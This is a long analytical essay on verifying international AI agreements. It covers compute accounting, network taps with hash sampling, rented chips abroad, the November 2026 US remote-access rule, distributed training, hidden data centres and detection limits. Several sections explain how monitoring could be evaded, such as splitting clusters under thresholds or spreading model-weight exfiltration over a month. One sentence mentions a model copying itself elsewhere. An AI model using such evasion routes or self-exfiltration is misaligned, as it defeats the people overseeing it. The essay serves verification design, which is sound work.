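With 300 checks, an auditor has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 1 per cent of records are false. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the auditor needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. These figures don't depend on the size of the data centre, but they assume that a check always recognises a false record.

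Sampling could therefore expose false claims that compute accounting would miss. If each record covers the same amount of time and 1 per cent of the records are false, the false ones account for 100,000 of the 10 million chip-hours. Misjudging utilisation by less than one percentage point would hide a gap of that size.

### Checking records against the network

Sampling cannot reveal work the operator left out of the records. Cankaya would therefore use network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, so that the operator cannot choose what is recorded. For inference, taps would cover every connection into and out of a group of a few hundred chips.

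Those data include customers' prompts and possibly the model itself, so the operator would not want a rival government to see them. Each tap therefore sends the auditor only a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, but changing the data even slightly produces a different hash. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data and show which computation generated those data.

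The check takes place inside the data centre, on computers with no outside connection. Cankaya suggests at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each set repeats the work separately, and a result leaves the room only if their results match. The operator can inspect every outgoing message and change when it is sent, so that the auditor's equipment cannot leak secrets through the timing.

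Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. A system called CIVET analysed radiation measurements from warheads and showed inspectors only whether a warhead had passed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) links hash checks to compute accounting. If enough randomly chosen hashes match work that the auditor can reproduce, the cluster would not have had the time or spare capacity for much else. The auditor must still estimate how long the verified work should have taken, which depends on utilisation, but would be estimating utilisation for known code on known chips.

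Cankaya doubts that totals are enough, because an agreement might ban certain uses of an approved model and a count of operations cannot show which uses were banned. Baker and colleagues also want to examine models, data and code, but they use compute accounting to show that the operator has declared all of them. The two approaches are compatible, though Cankaya's needs a much more detailed record.

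### What exists so far

Network taps are widely sold commercial products. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to record traffic in Frankfurt. Taps that two hostile governments could both rely on are still at the design stage, and Cankaya's plan needs engineers to build a prototype and test it by attacking it. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips in a training cluster exchange enormous amounts of data with each other. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle that internal traffic, and the engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether they can do so at the necessary speeds.

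The checking room is also still a proposal, although researchers have built and tested some of its components separately. The operator and auditor would have to agree beforehand on what to do when a check fails, because either cheating or a faulty cable could produce a wrong hash.

Cryptography might eventually make the room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a model produced a certain output without revealing the model's weights. Cankaya cites a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 300 checks would take one chip just under three days. That is feasible, but the proof uses whole-number arithmetic, so its results differ slightly from those of the operator's chips. Cankaya considers it an unsolved problem to reproduce the chips' rounding exactly inside such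 a proof.

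## What does the balance miss when computing is rented, scattered or hidden?

An auditor who can account for every chip-hour in a data centre may still not know which country the customers are in, whether other sites are training the same model, or how many data centres are missing from the list. In each case the auditor may have measured correctly within the wrong boundary, as hydrologists do when groundwater flows beneath the ridge they take for the edge of a basin. Hydrologists can notice the error because the lost water was measured as rain and leaves a residual in the water budget, whereas a chip account may show no such discrepancy.

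### Chips in one country, users in another

Suppose country A has 100,000 AI chips and country B has 20,000, and companies in B rent 30,000 of A's chips over a network.

| | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips located there | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Chips its companies use | 70,000 | 50,000 | 120,000 |

Neither row leaves a residual. Inspectors who visited every site in B would find exactly the 20,000 chips on the register, but they would underestimate the computing B's companies use by 60 per cent.

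ChinaTalk puts China's rented capacity at about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls it "the mother of all uncertainties". It built up the figure project by project. The biggest variable was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in South-East Asia, and narrower ranges where a company's chip count was confirmed. For American, European and other Asian data centres, it relied on tender documents and press reports.

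The multiplier he then applied for undiscovered access has the same weakness as the detection rate in smuggling estimates, because no one can tell from a list of known rentals how many others exist. If the documented projects totaled 700,000 H100e, for example, a multiplier of 1.2 would give 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million.

There is also a problem with what the figure counts. ChinaTalk points out that American customers could presumably rent some of the same chips. Access is therefore not conserved: two countries can both have access to one chip, and a world total of accessible chips could exceed the number of chips that exist. Rented chip-hours avoid this, because an hour sold to one customer can't be sold to another. The account an auditor needs is:

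chip-hours available = hours sold to customers, by country + provider's own use + idle time and overhead + residual

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader disputes this in a comment under the article, probably correctly. During training, chips exchange data mainly with one another, inside the building. The developer sends the program and training data beforehand and fetches the weights afterwards, and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly affects either. Latency would matter more if a developer could rent only small groups of chips in many places. The reader thinks restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle than latency.

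### What customer checks would add

Banks have to establish who their customers are and where the money comes from. A similar "know your customer" duty on cloud companies would help show who uses rented computing, which the balance misses. The Biden administration proposed a rule on such customer checks in January 2024. ChinaTalk thinks this reporting could have the most impact where companies collaborate on building data centres, particularly in South-East Asia. In its author's experience, the least understood part of the trade is Chinese access to neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. He has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for access, but doesn't know how many companies agreed or how much computing they supplied. ChinaTalk would also like the US government to make Nvidia disclose who uses the chips of foreign neoclouds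 in South-East Asia.

Designers of international agreements have paid less attention to rented computing than the size of the rental market would suggest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight detailed proposals into categories. Seven proposals include a register of chip locations, but only two include customer checks by companies that rent out computing.

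A customer check can fail if the customer is a front for somebody else, so the provider has to trace ownership as well as names. The check also makes the auditor depend on the provider, who earns money from the customer. Buyers' reports offer an independent record. If providers report selling 10 million chip-hours to companies from one country, and those companies report buying 14 million, some sales have gone unreported. Like mirror statistics in trade, this comparison fails if both sides omit the same contract. In that case, a power meter at the data centre could show whether the hours sold, together with idle time, roughly account for the hours available.

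This requires providers to reveal who their customers are and how much computing each one buys, which is commercially sensitive, but nobody has to see the customers' models or data. If providers reported only totals by country, and inspectors checked a random sample of contracts, the auditor would learn even less about any one customer.

### The American rule of November 2026

For years, American export controls required a licence to send advanced chips to China, or to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a foreign data centre. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. In the meantime, the Commerce Department acted under its existing powers.

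The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates rented computing through the supply of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, wherever located, that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, and officials decide applications case by case.

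The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre begins supplying significant computing to such companies after its chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever transfers the chips needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

According to the official summary, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who ultimately owns them. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the summary puts the risk of diversion above normal, also need a separate licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence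 requirement if they file monthly reports.

"Significant" has a number attached. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), it means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the threshold is:

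12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

ChinaTalk's central estimate of rented computing is about 1,350 times this threshold, so the rule presumably covers much of the existing trade, including any large rentals by companies such as Megaspeed.

The rule helps a balance mainly because somebody must now ask who the user is. It is less clear how much an auditor could learn from the answers. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so a careless exporter has some reason not to find out, although the duty of due diligence discourages this. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Chips that run a recommender by day could do other work at night, so an auditor would still need to account for an exempt data centre's chip-hours. The restrictions concern overseas data centres, so they do not appear to cover a Chinese company that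 rents chips inside the United States.

A few weeks of operation cannot show whether the rule works. After the 90 days have passed, licence applications can be compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100e. If they cover only a small fraction of that capacity, the number of applications alone will not show whether ChinaTalk's figure was too high, the trade has stopped, or many providers have not applied.

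### One training run, many sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each work on a different portion of the data, then combine their results to update the model. They do this at every step, often every few seconds, so developers put the chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

Developers can also train a model at several distant sites. Each site receives a full copy of the model and trains it separately for, say, 500 steps. The sites then exchange their changes, combine them into one updated model and resume training from it.

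Sites that train a model together can spend much less time waiting if they exchange their changes less often. For a model of 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full set of changes occupies 200 gigabytes and takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the chips spend 94 per cent of their time waiting. Exchanging changes only every 500 steps reduces the wait to 160 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of work, or about 3 per cent of the time.

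Besides the waiting, the sites' copies of the model drift apart while they work separately, and combining them may undo some of the learning. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method of this kind, DiLoCo, on language models of up to 400 million parameters. Eight groups of chips that exchanged 500 times less data than usual produced models as good as those from ordinary training. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with chips on three continents, and reported that the chips were computing for 83 to 96 per cent of the time.

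Training INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 170 times fewer than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Larger models have more changes to exchange, and more sites mean more copies drifting apart, so these early results don't show how much efficiency a run of 10²⁵ operations would lose.

A loss of efficiency helps the auditor. If a developer needs 30 per cent more chip-hours to produce the same model and does not declare the run, the residual in a full account also grows by 30 per cent.

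### Why the threshold should not stop at the fence

Suppose the law requires a report from any site with more than 1,000 chips. A developer with 20 sites of 900 chips each doesn't have to report any of its 18,000 chips, so the auditor learns nothing about them. The developer may not be trying to hide anything, since companies spread their machines over many sites for ordinary reasons such as the supply of electricity.

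The November rule partly addresses this. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one cluster between two buildings. It is less clear whether two competing cloud companies count as "linked" when one customer trains a model on both. Morrison Foerster expects how sites are added together to be a key subject of public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Adding up what each customer rents from all providers would close this gap, but no single provider has those figures.

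A count of all chips does not depend on the size of sites. If factories made 130,000 chips and the registered sites hold 112,000, 18,000 are missing, whether in one building or in 20. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion about tracking chips from the factory onwards. They accept that small numbers are easier to obtain illicitly, for example during transport, but find no cluster size at which tracking stops working. Baker and colleagues likewise aim to rule out "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as well as hidden data centres.

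An audit has to decide which groups of chips are too small to count, but a large project could be split among them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². It would also prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. One such group therefore poses little threat to the ban, but 100 of them working together could reach 10²⁴ in 18 days, or in 36 if splitting the work halved their efficiency. The exemption for small groups is safe only if somebody can tell whether they belong to the same project.

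To restore the balance, an auditor would compare the factories' output with a register that includes small owners, then visit a random sample of those owners. As with re-running samples of declared work, a few hundred visits would probably be enough to expose a register in which 1 per cent of the entries were false. But the register would have to include universities, hospitals and start-ups that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and they would have to report whenever they sold or scrapped a machine. This would intrude on far more owners than inspecting a few hundred large data centres, though each would reveal very little.

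### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

The balance doesn't cover a hidden data centre, and nobody there will supply records. But the data centre still needs a building, electricity, cooling and chips, each of which can reveal it.

Large sites are conspicuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a power draw of about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, and a 2023 estimate that only around 500 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts. Inspectors could visit that many sites, and although the number has certainly grown since, it would have to grow a great deal before a list of them became unmanageable.

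Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. A data centre differs from other large buildings mainly in its cooling equipment, which it needs because nearly all the electricity that enters it leaves as heat. Several proposals would add infrared images, which show heat directly.

Epoch AI's catalogue shows what outsiders can learn from public information. Its researchers find candidates in published sources, then confirm the details from building permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten used a version that located the sites of 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. A serious search could find at least the later figure of 44 per cent of AI computing power, because Epoch AI looks only for large sites and cannot compel anyone to answer.

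Tracing chips to their owners has worked better than finding the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in the Chinese total and 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The residual is therefore 22 per cent when chips are counted by owner, compared with 85 per cent when they are counted by site. Even the smaller residual is 45 times the size of a 100,000-chip cluster, so the balance could not reveal a hidden cluster of that size.

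The next table compares what satellites can find with the limits that two sets of rules would impose. Each H100 is assumed to need 1.3 kilowatts and reach 40 per cent utilisation. The last row also uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt.

| Group of chips | H100s | Power | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group allowed outside monitored sites by Scher and colleagues | 16 | 0.02 MW | 5 years |
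| Threshold of the November 2026 rule | 760 | 1 MW | 38 days |
| Smallest site that satellites find reliably | 7,700–10,000 | 10 MW | 3–4 days |

In less than a week, a site just too small for satellites to find reliably could perform the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues would prohibit, and in about a month it could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵. Satellites are therefore useful for finding the largest projects but not for enforcing either rule in the table.

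### Can a large site stay secret?

Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and because frontier development needs thousands of them. They believe the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today. Images alone could hardly verify its limit of 16 chips, so intelligence agencies and police would combine images with supply records, compulsory reports, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to places that a state has not declared.

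Electricity is imperfect evidence because a search of the grid would miss a data centre with its own power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly, since some military reactors already produce on the order of 100 megawatts. It also cautions that some detection methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

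Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that hidden sites will stay detectable. They expect the search for them to fail first among an agreement's tasks, before monitoring known sites and tracking new chips. As developers learn to do more with less computing, a violation fits into a smaller building. Smaller buildings look more like ordinary ones, and there are far more of them to check. The same work would also need fewer employees and leave fewer documents.

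The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Scher and colleagues warn that new methods of development could weaken their agreement, and that delay lets hardware spread. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that satellites can find large sites now. They disagree mostly about how long a dangerous project will continue to need a large site, which images of buildings cannot show.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their main forms of verification. For hidden sites, they rely more on whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could start on these with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. A whistleblower programme, for instance, depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

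Like satellite imagery, whistleblowing works best for large sites. If each employee independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, a site with 200 employees would have an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one report, while a site with 20 would have an 18 per cent chance. Both figures are probably too high, because real employees would not act independently. An owner would choose them for loyalty, and they would all face the same threats.

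Factory records cannot locate a hidden data centre, but they can show how many chips are not in any known one, and using them compromises the confidentiality of a few manufacturers rather than everybody's. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is tracked into a monitored site, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can join them. Hydrologists have the same difficulty with the water already in an aquifer when they install the first gauge, because they can record every later change and still not know how much was there at the start.

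The opening stock would become a smaller share of the total as new chips came to outnumber old ones. If the number of chips without a named owner stayed at 4.5 million while the total grew to 45 million, the residual would fall from 22 to 10 per cent. But there would be just as many of these chips as before, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them each year.

Verification is most intrusive when inspectors search for the opening stock. A challenge inspection may take foreign inspectors into a factory or military base that contains no AI chips, and the owner will have exposed other secrets for nothing. Intelligence agencies can search without permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence, and Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such evidence harder to verify. A credible count of missing chips would help limit the number of inspections. If inspectors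 knew that 50,000 chips were unaccounted for, they could justify a request to enter a building, and once they had found 49,000, they could reasonably stop requesting inspections.

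## Can the movement of data be balanced?

Inspectors who find a hidden data centre may be too late to stop a model trained there from leaving the country. A river loses the water that a farmer diverts, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors cannot detect the transfer by counting the stock. They can detect it only by measuring the flux while the copy is crossing the boundary.

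An auditor who counts chips a year late can still find that 10,000 are missing, but data transfers can be audited only if a meter was running when the data moved and nobody has altered the record since. The data balance also has to be far more sensitive, with a detection limit smaller than one model, because a thief needs only a single copy.

### Where a flow does balance

Computers send data over a network in short blocks called packets, and machines called routers pass each packet on towards its destination. A router in the middle of a network should send out whatever comes in. This property is called flow conservation. The Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures' *flow conservation* (2004) defines it as the property that no point in the network except the source and the sink creates or stores flow.

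In 1998, researchers at the University of California, Davis, published WATCHERS, a protocol that used this property to find routers that discarded or misdirected traffic. Each router counted the data passing over its links and regularly shared its counts with the others. The routers then checked whether the counts from the two ends of each link matched, and whether each router had passed on about as much data as it had received.

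Suppose router A sends 500 megabytes through B to C, which should pass them on, but B discards 50. If B's counter shows that it sent 450 to C, B's account is 50 short. If an attacker falsifies that counter to show 500, it contradicts C's, which shows 450 received. If the attacker also changes C's counter to 500, C's account is 50 short, because C has only 450 to pass on. The attacker therefore has to control every router from B onward until the data reach a place where nobody expects them to go further.

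Hughes, Aura and Bishop (2000), in *Using Conservation of Flow as a Security Mechanism in Network Protocols*, showed that an attacker could defeat WATCHERS because the protocol relied on conservation of flow without sufficiently checking the assumptions behind it. They suggested improvements that would make the method valid. One general weakness of such a balance is that equal totals don't prove that the packets leaving a router are the ones that entered it, since the router could discard one packet and invent another of the same size.

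Routers that work properly also lose packets when the network is congested. If 1 per cent is a normal loss, a compromised router handling 500 megabytes could discard several megabytes without looking unusual. Researchers eventually abandoned WATCHERS, partly because of this ambiguity and partly because of the extra work it gave the routers.

A data centre is harder to audit than a router because it is both a source and a sink of data. It may take in training data for weeks and send out almost nothing, or turn a one-line request into a long video. Its inflow need not match its outflow, and the change in its stored data cannot explain the difference, because its computers create and delete files all the time.

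Copying data leaves no residual, even on a cable where the flow balances. A network tap, like those Cankaya would use to check workloads, duplicates every packet without changing the counts at either end.

A flow balance could still help an auditor check that the meters cover every connection. If a telecoms company's meters show 1,000 terabytes leaving a data centre and the operator's meters show 900, either a meter is wrong or some of the traffic went unreported. The comparison would not reveal a cable that both sets of meters leave out.

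### One terabyte in 80 seconds

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second could send it in:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80 seconds

If a data centre kept that connection full all day, it would send 1,080 terabytes, so the model would be less than 0.1 per cent of the day's traffic. If the traffic typically varied by 5 per cent (54 terabytes) from one day to the next, the detection limit under the nuclear inspectors' formula would be 178 terabytes, the size of 178 such models.

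Sites with less traffic are easier to monitor. Verizon (2026), the American telecoms company, reports that one of its French data centres received 170 terabytes and sent 190 over a year. That is about half a terabyte sent per day, so the model would equal two days of ordinary outbound traffic. If the daily figure typically varied by 20 per cent, the detection limit would be about 0.34 terabytes, and sending the whole model in one day would probably raise an alarm.

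A patient thief could spread the transfer over a month, adding only 33 gigabytes a day, about a tenth of the daily detection limit. Adding up the month's readings would not catch it either, because the limit for the monthly total would be about 1.9 terabytes even if the daily variations were independent. Someone taking 155 grams of plutonium a week would have the same advantage.

The yearly total would not help detect a stolen model, because Verizon states it as 0.00019 exabytes (190 terabytes), which is precise only to the nearest 10 terabytes, and the model could be hidden by the rounding. The site could also send out the whole model in nine minutes, since its connections could carry 1.82 gigabytes a second, about 300 times its average outgoing traffic.

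Training spread over several sites should be easier to notice, because the sites have to keep exchanging data. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, each site sent 200 gigabytes roughly every 5,000 seconds. That is more than 3 terabytes a day, about six times the French site's total outgoing traffic, and it would continue for as long as the training did. But at a data centre that sends 1,080 terabytes a day, this extra traffic would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

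### The same model in fewer bytes

An auditor also can't be sure how many bytes to look for. Developers often store models at two bytes per parameter, which would make the trillion-parameter model 2 terabytes. Rounding each parameter to half a byte reduces the model to 0.5 terabytes, usually with only a modest loss of quality, and the transfer then takes 40 seconds. A recipient who already has an earlier version needs only the changes. If 1 per cent of the parameters have changed, the sender has to transfer 10 gigabytes, at one byte per changed parameter, plus a list of which parameters changed.

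Unlike water, data can shrink without any loss of information, so compression can also make two accurate meters disagree. If a computer compresses text to a quarter of its size before sending it on, the meter on the incoming side reads four times as much as the meter on the outgoing side.

Encryption, by contrast, hides the content of data but hardly changes the volume. A meter cannot distinguish an encrypted terabyte of model weights from an encrypted terabyte of company backups or high-definition video (roughly 300 hours). It can still record when the data left and which address they went to first, though the recipient may forward them.

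Microsoft faced this problem two decades ago. Mortier, Donnelly and colleagues at Microsoft Research reported that 93 per cent of the traffic on the company's network travelled inside IPsec, a standard for protecting data in transit, which limited what network monitors could observe. They argued that only the computers at the two ends can correctly interpret the traffic, and proposed recording it there. That is sensible for a company monitoring its own network, but an auditor would have to rely on records from computers that the suspect controls.

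An auditor could keep hashes of all declared models and check outgoing files against them, but a thief could evade the check by changing a single parameter or encrypting the file. Recognising the model reliably would require the decryption keys for everyone's traffic. The random checks that Cankaya proposes would avoid this problem, because the operator has to link the selected data to declared work, whatever the data contain.

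### Eighty terabytes in four suitcases

Data can also leave or arrive without using a network. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers loaded the data onto about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which their employer had rented at a Malaysian data centre, and planned to take the finished model home.

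The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives the 80 terabytes as the amount on each drive, which would make 4,800 terabytes in all. Huang and Lin's wording suggests a total of 80 terabytes, or about 1.3 per drive. The smaller figure is much more plausible, because even the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes.

If the journey took a day door to door, the suitcases carried data at an average of 7.4 gigabits a second, faster than many office connections. A 100-gigabit connection could have moved the same data in under two hours, but any meter along the way would have recorded the transfer. A network meter at the data centre would not have registered the data in the suitcases, provided that the engineers connected the drives on the data centre's side of the meter.

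The return journey would be even easier to conceal. A one-terabyte model fits on a drive smaller than a stick of chewing gum, and a customs officer who found the drive couldn't read it without the password.

An account of chip-hours would be more likely to record the project. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the company had rented 2,400, enough for about 1.7 million chip-hours a month, and the provider would presumably have billed somebody for them. If the chips were as fast as H100s, the rental would be about three times the threshold in the American rule of November 2026. American controls did not generally prohibit such rentals in early 2025, so the flight may not have broken any export rule. Malaysia was verifying the reports that June, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

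### What European data centres have to report

The European Union has tried to collect traffic figures, though to judge sustainability rather than to find hidden AI work. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Their operators must report each year how much data entered and left the computer room, and the incoming and outgoing capacity of its connections.

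Operators may measure the traffic themselves or use figures from their customers or telecoms companies. An auditor would prefer to compare both, but the regulation does not require this. The Commission and national governments can see the figures for individual sites but must keep them confidential. The public gets totals and averages for each country and the whole EU, and the list of figures to publish doesn't include traffic.

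In the first round, 770 data centres reported, or 35 per cent of an estimated 2,199, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). In Germany 335 of 456 reported, but in Sweden only 7 of 103 did, and the study had no usable data from six countries. The compliance rate is unclear because nobody knows how many of the 2,199 are large enough to have to report, and some of the 770 are below the threshold. The 35 per cent also describes participation in the scheme as a whole, and because the study did not select traffic for analysis, it doesn't show how many operators supplied traffic figures.

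Even the electricity figures show signs of error. On average, the sites reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which would use about 150 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load. The average reported use was 15 million, or 10 per cent of that. The median figures give a more believable 48 per cent. A few operators who entered the wrong unit could have caused the difference. The same mistake is easy to make with traffic. The regulation specifies capacity in gigabytes a second, but the form Verizon filled in has the label "Gbps", the usual abbreviation for gigabits a second, and a gigabit is an eighth of a gigabyte. Verizon avoided the ambiguity by writing "GBps" beside its number.

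Traffic is difficult to report even for an operator who gets the units right. Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres, complains that there is no standard procedure for calculating it and that operators are unsure where the measurement boundary lies. Colocation companies, which run about half of the data centres that reported, rent out space and power to customers who bring their own machines. They do not manage those customers' traffic and have no easy way to get the figures.

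DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wants the EU to drop the traffic figures. It argues that they reveal little about energy efficiency, since a single video server may send more data than a whole data centre running business software, and moving a cache (a store of frequently requested files) between data centres can change traffic dramatically with little effect on power use. The efficiency argument is convincing but irrelevant to an auditor looking for unexplained transfers. However, moving a cache for legitimate reasons could mislead that auditor, because it could look like a large unexplained transfer.

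The EU seems likely to drop the traffic figures, as the industry wants. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would remove them because the EU's new sustainability label for data centres will not use them and some parts of the industry have had difficulty reporting them. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, lists the main revisions made in July and mentions no change to this removal. The Commission put the rules forward in September, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

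An auditor would lose little without these figures, because a yearly total can't reveal a transfer that takes 80 seconds. A useful scheme would need readings every few minutes from meters that the operator could not alter.

### Limiting what can leave

AI developers have their own reason to watch outgoing traffic, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the product of an expensive training run. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The limit is meant to take advantage of the weights' size, since a terabyte of data can't leave unnoticed in a single packet the way a password can.

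Suppose a model writes 100 billion tokens a day for its users, which is 400 gigabytes of text at about four bytes per token. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 500 gigabytes a day, a thief who leaves the normal service running can send out only 100 gigabytes a day. Stealing the one-terabyte model would take ten days instead of 80 seconds, or five days if the thief first rounded each parameter to half a byte. This would give the developer more time to notice the break-in.

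The limit applies to the amount of data leaving, whatever the data contains, so encryption doesn't defeat it. It works less well for services that send out images and video, because their legitimate traffic may be many times the size of the model. Developers also have to copy new models to other data centres, and a thief might use the same approved route.

These limits protect a developer from thieves, and perhaps from a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere, but a developer that wants to send its own model abroad can raise the limit or carry the model out on a drive. They would help an auditor only if somebody independent controlled the connection and searched people leaving the building.

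## How much undeclared computing could escape detection?

Every mass balance has a detection limit, which nuclear inspectors calculate as 3.3 times its standard error. For AI computing, the limit ranges from about ten chips at a company that opens all its sites to several million H100e for the whole world. These figures depend on assumptions because nobody has measured most of the errors.

### All the world's chips

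A world balance would compare the chips that factories have made with the chips that owners declare. Assume that this comparison has a standard error of 5 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025:

σ = 20 million × 0.05 = 1 million H100e

detection limit = 3.3 × 1 million = 3.3 million H100e

That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China can use. At 40 per cent utilisation, 3.3 million H100s could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day.

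An error of 5 per cent is optimistic for public data. Epoch AI's ranges for particular chips mostly correspond to a standard error of roughly 25 per cent. If 25 chip models had equal shares of the total and independent errors, the error in the total would fall to 5 per cent (25 ÷ √25). But a few models dominate, and Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips alone equalled nearly 4 per cent of the world total. Factory records would be more accurate than estimates from revenue, but the auditor would still have to allow for chips that were broken or in transit.

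The limit also grows with the stock. If the total is now 45 million H100e and the error is still 5 per cent, the limit is 7.4 million.

### One country

If errors follow a normal distribution, a 90 per cent range is 3.3 standard errors wide, so its width is also the detection limit. ChinaTalk's range for China is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e:

σ = (4.8 − 1.8) ÷ 3.3 ≈ 0.9 million H100e

detection limit = 4.8 − 1.8 = 3.0 million H100e

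The limit is slightly larger than the central estimate of 2.8 million.

However, the range extends 2 million above the central estimate and only 1 million below it, so it makes more sense to treat the error as a multiple. The top of the range is 2.7 times the bottom, which means that China's true total would have to be about 2.7 times its declared total before the auditor had a 95 per cent chance of noticing. The limit would be 3 million undeclared H100e if China declared 1.8 million, and 4.7 million if it declared 2.8 million.

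Treating the errors in ChinaTalk's four parts as independent narrows the range to about 2.2 to 4.0 million and lowers the simple limit to 1.8 million. That is still more than 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so an auditor who compared only national totals could miss all of it.

### One company

Counting by serial number avoids most of this error, because inspectors look for particular chips instead of estimating a total. Assume that a company has 100,000 registered chips and that inspectors overlook or misread one in 10,000. About 10 chips will seem to be missing even if none are, with a standard error of about 3 (the square root of 10). The detection limit is about 10 chips beyond the 10 expected from error. Inspectors can also go back and look for each missing serial number, which should correct most of their mistakes.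 A gap of 50 chips would therefore be too large to attribute to inspection error, whereas error alone might explain a gap of a million H100e in the Chinese total.

This precision depends on access to every site, including warehouses and repair shops. If the company says 5,000 of its chips are in a building inspectors can't enter, all 5,000 could be somewhere else, however carefully the inspectors count the rest. To detect chips the company never registered, inspectors still need the manufacturer's records.

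### One data centre

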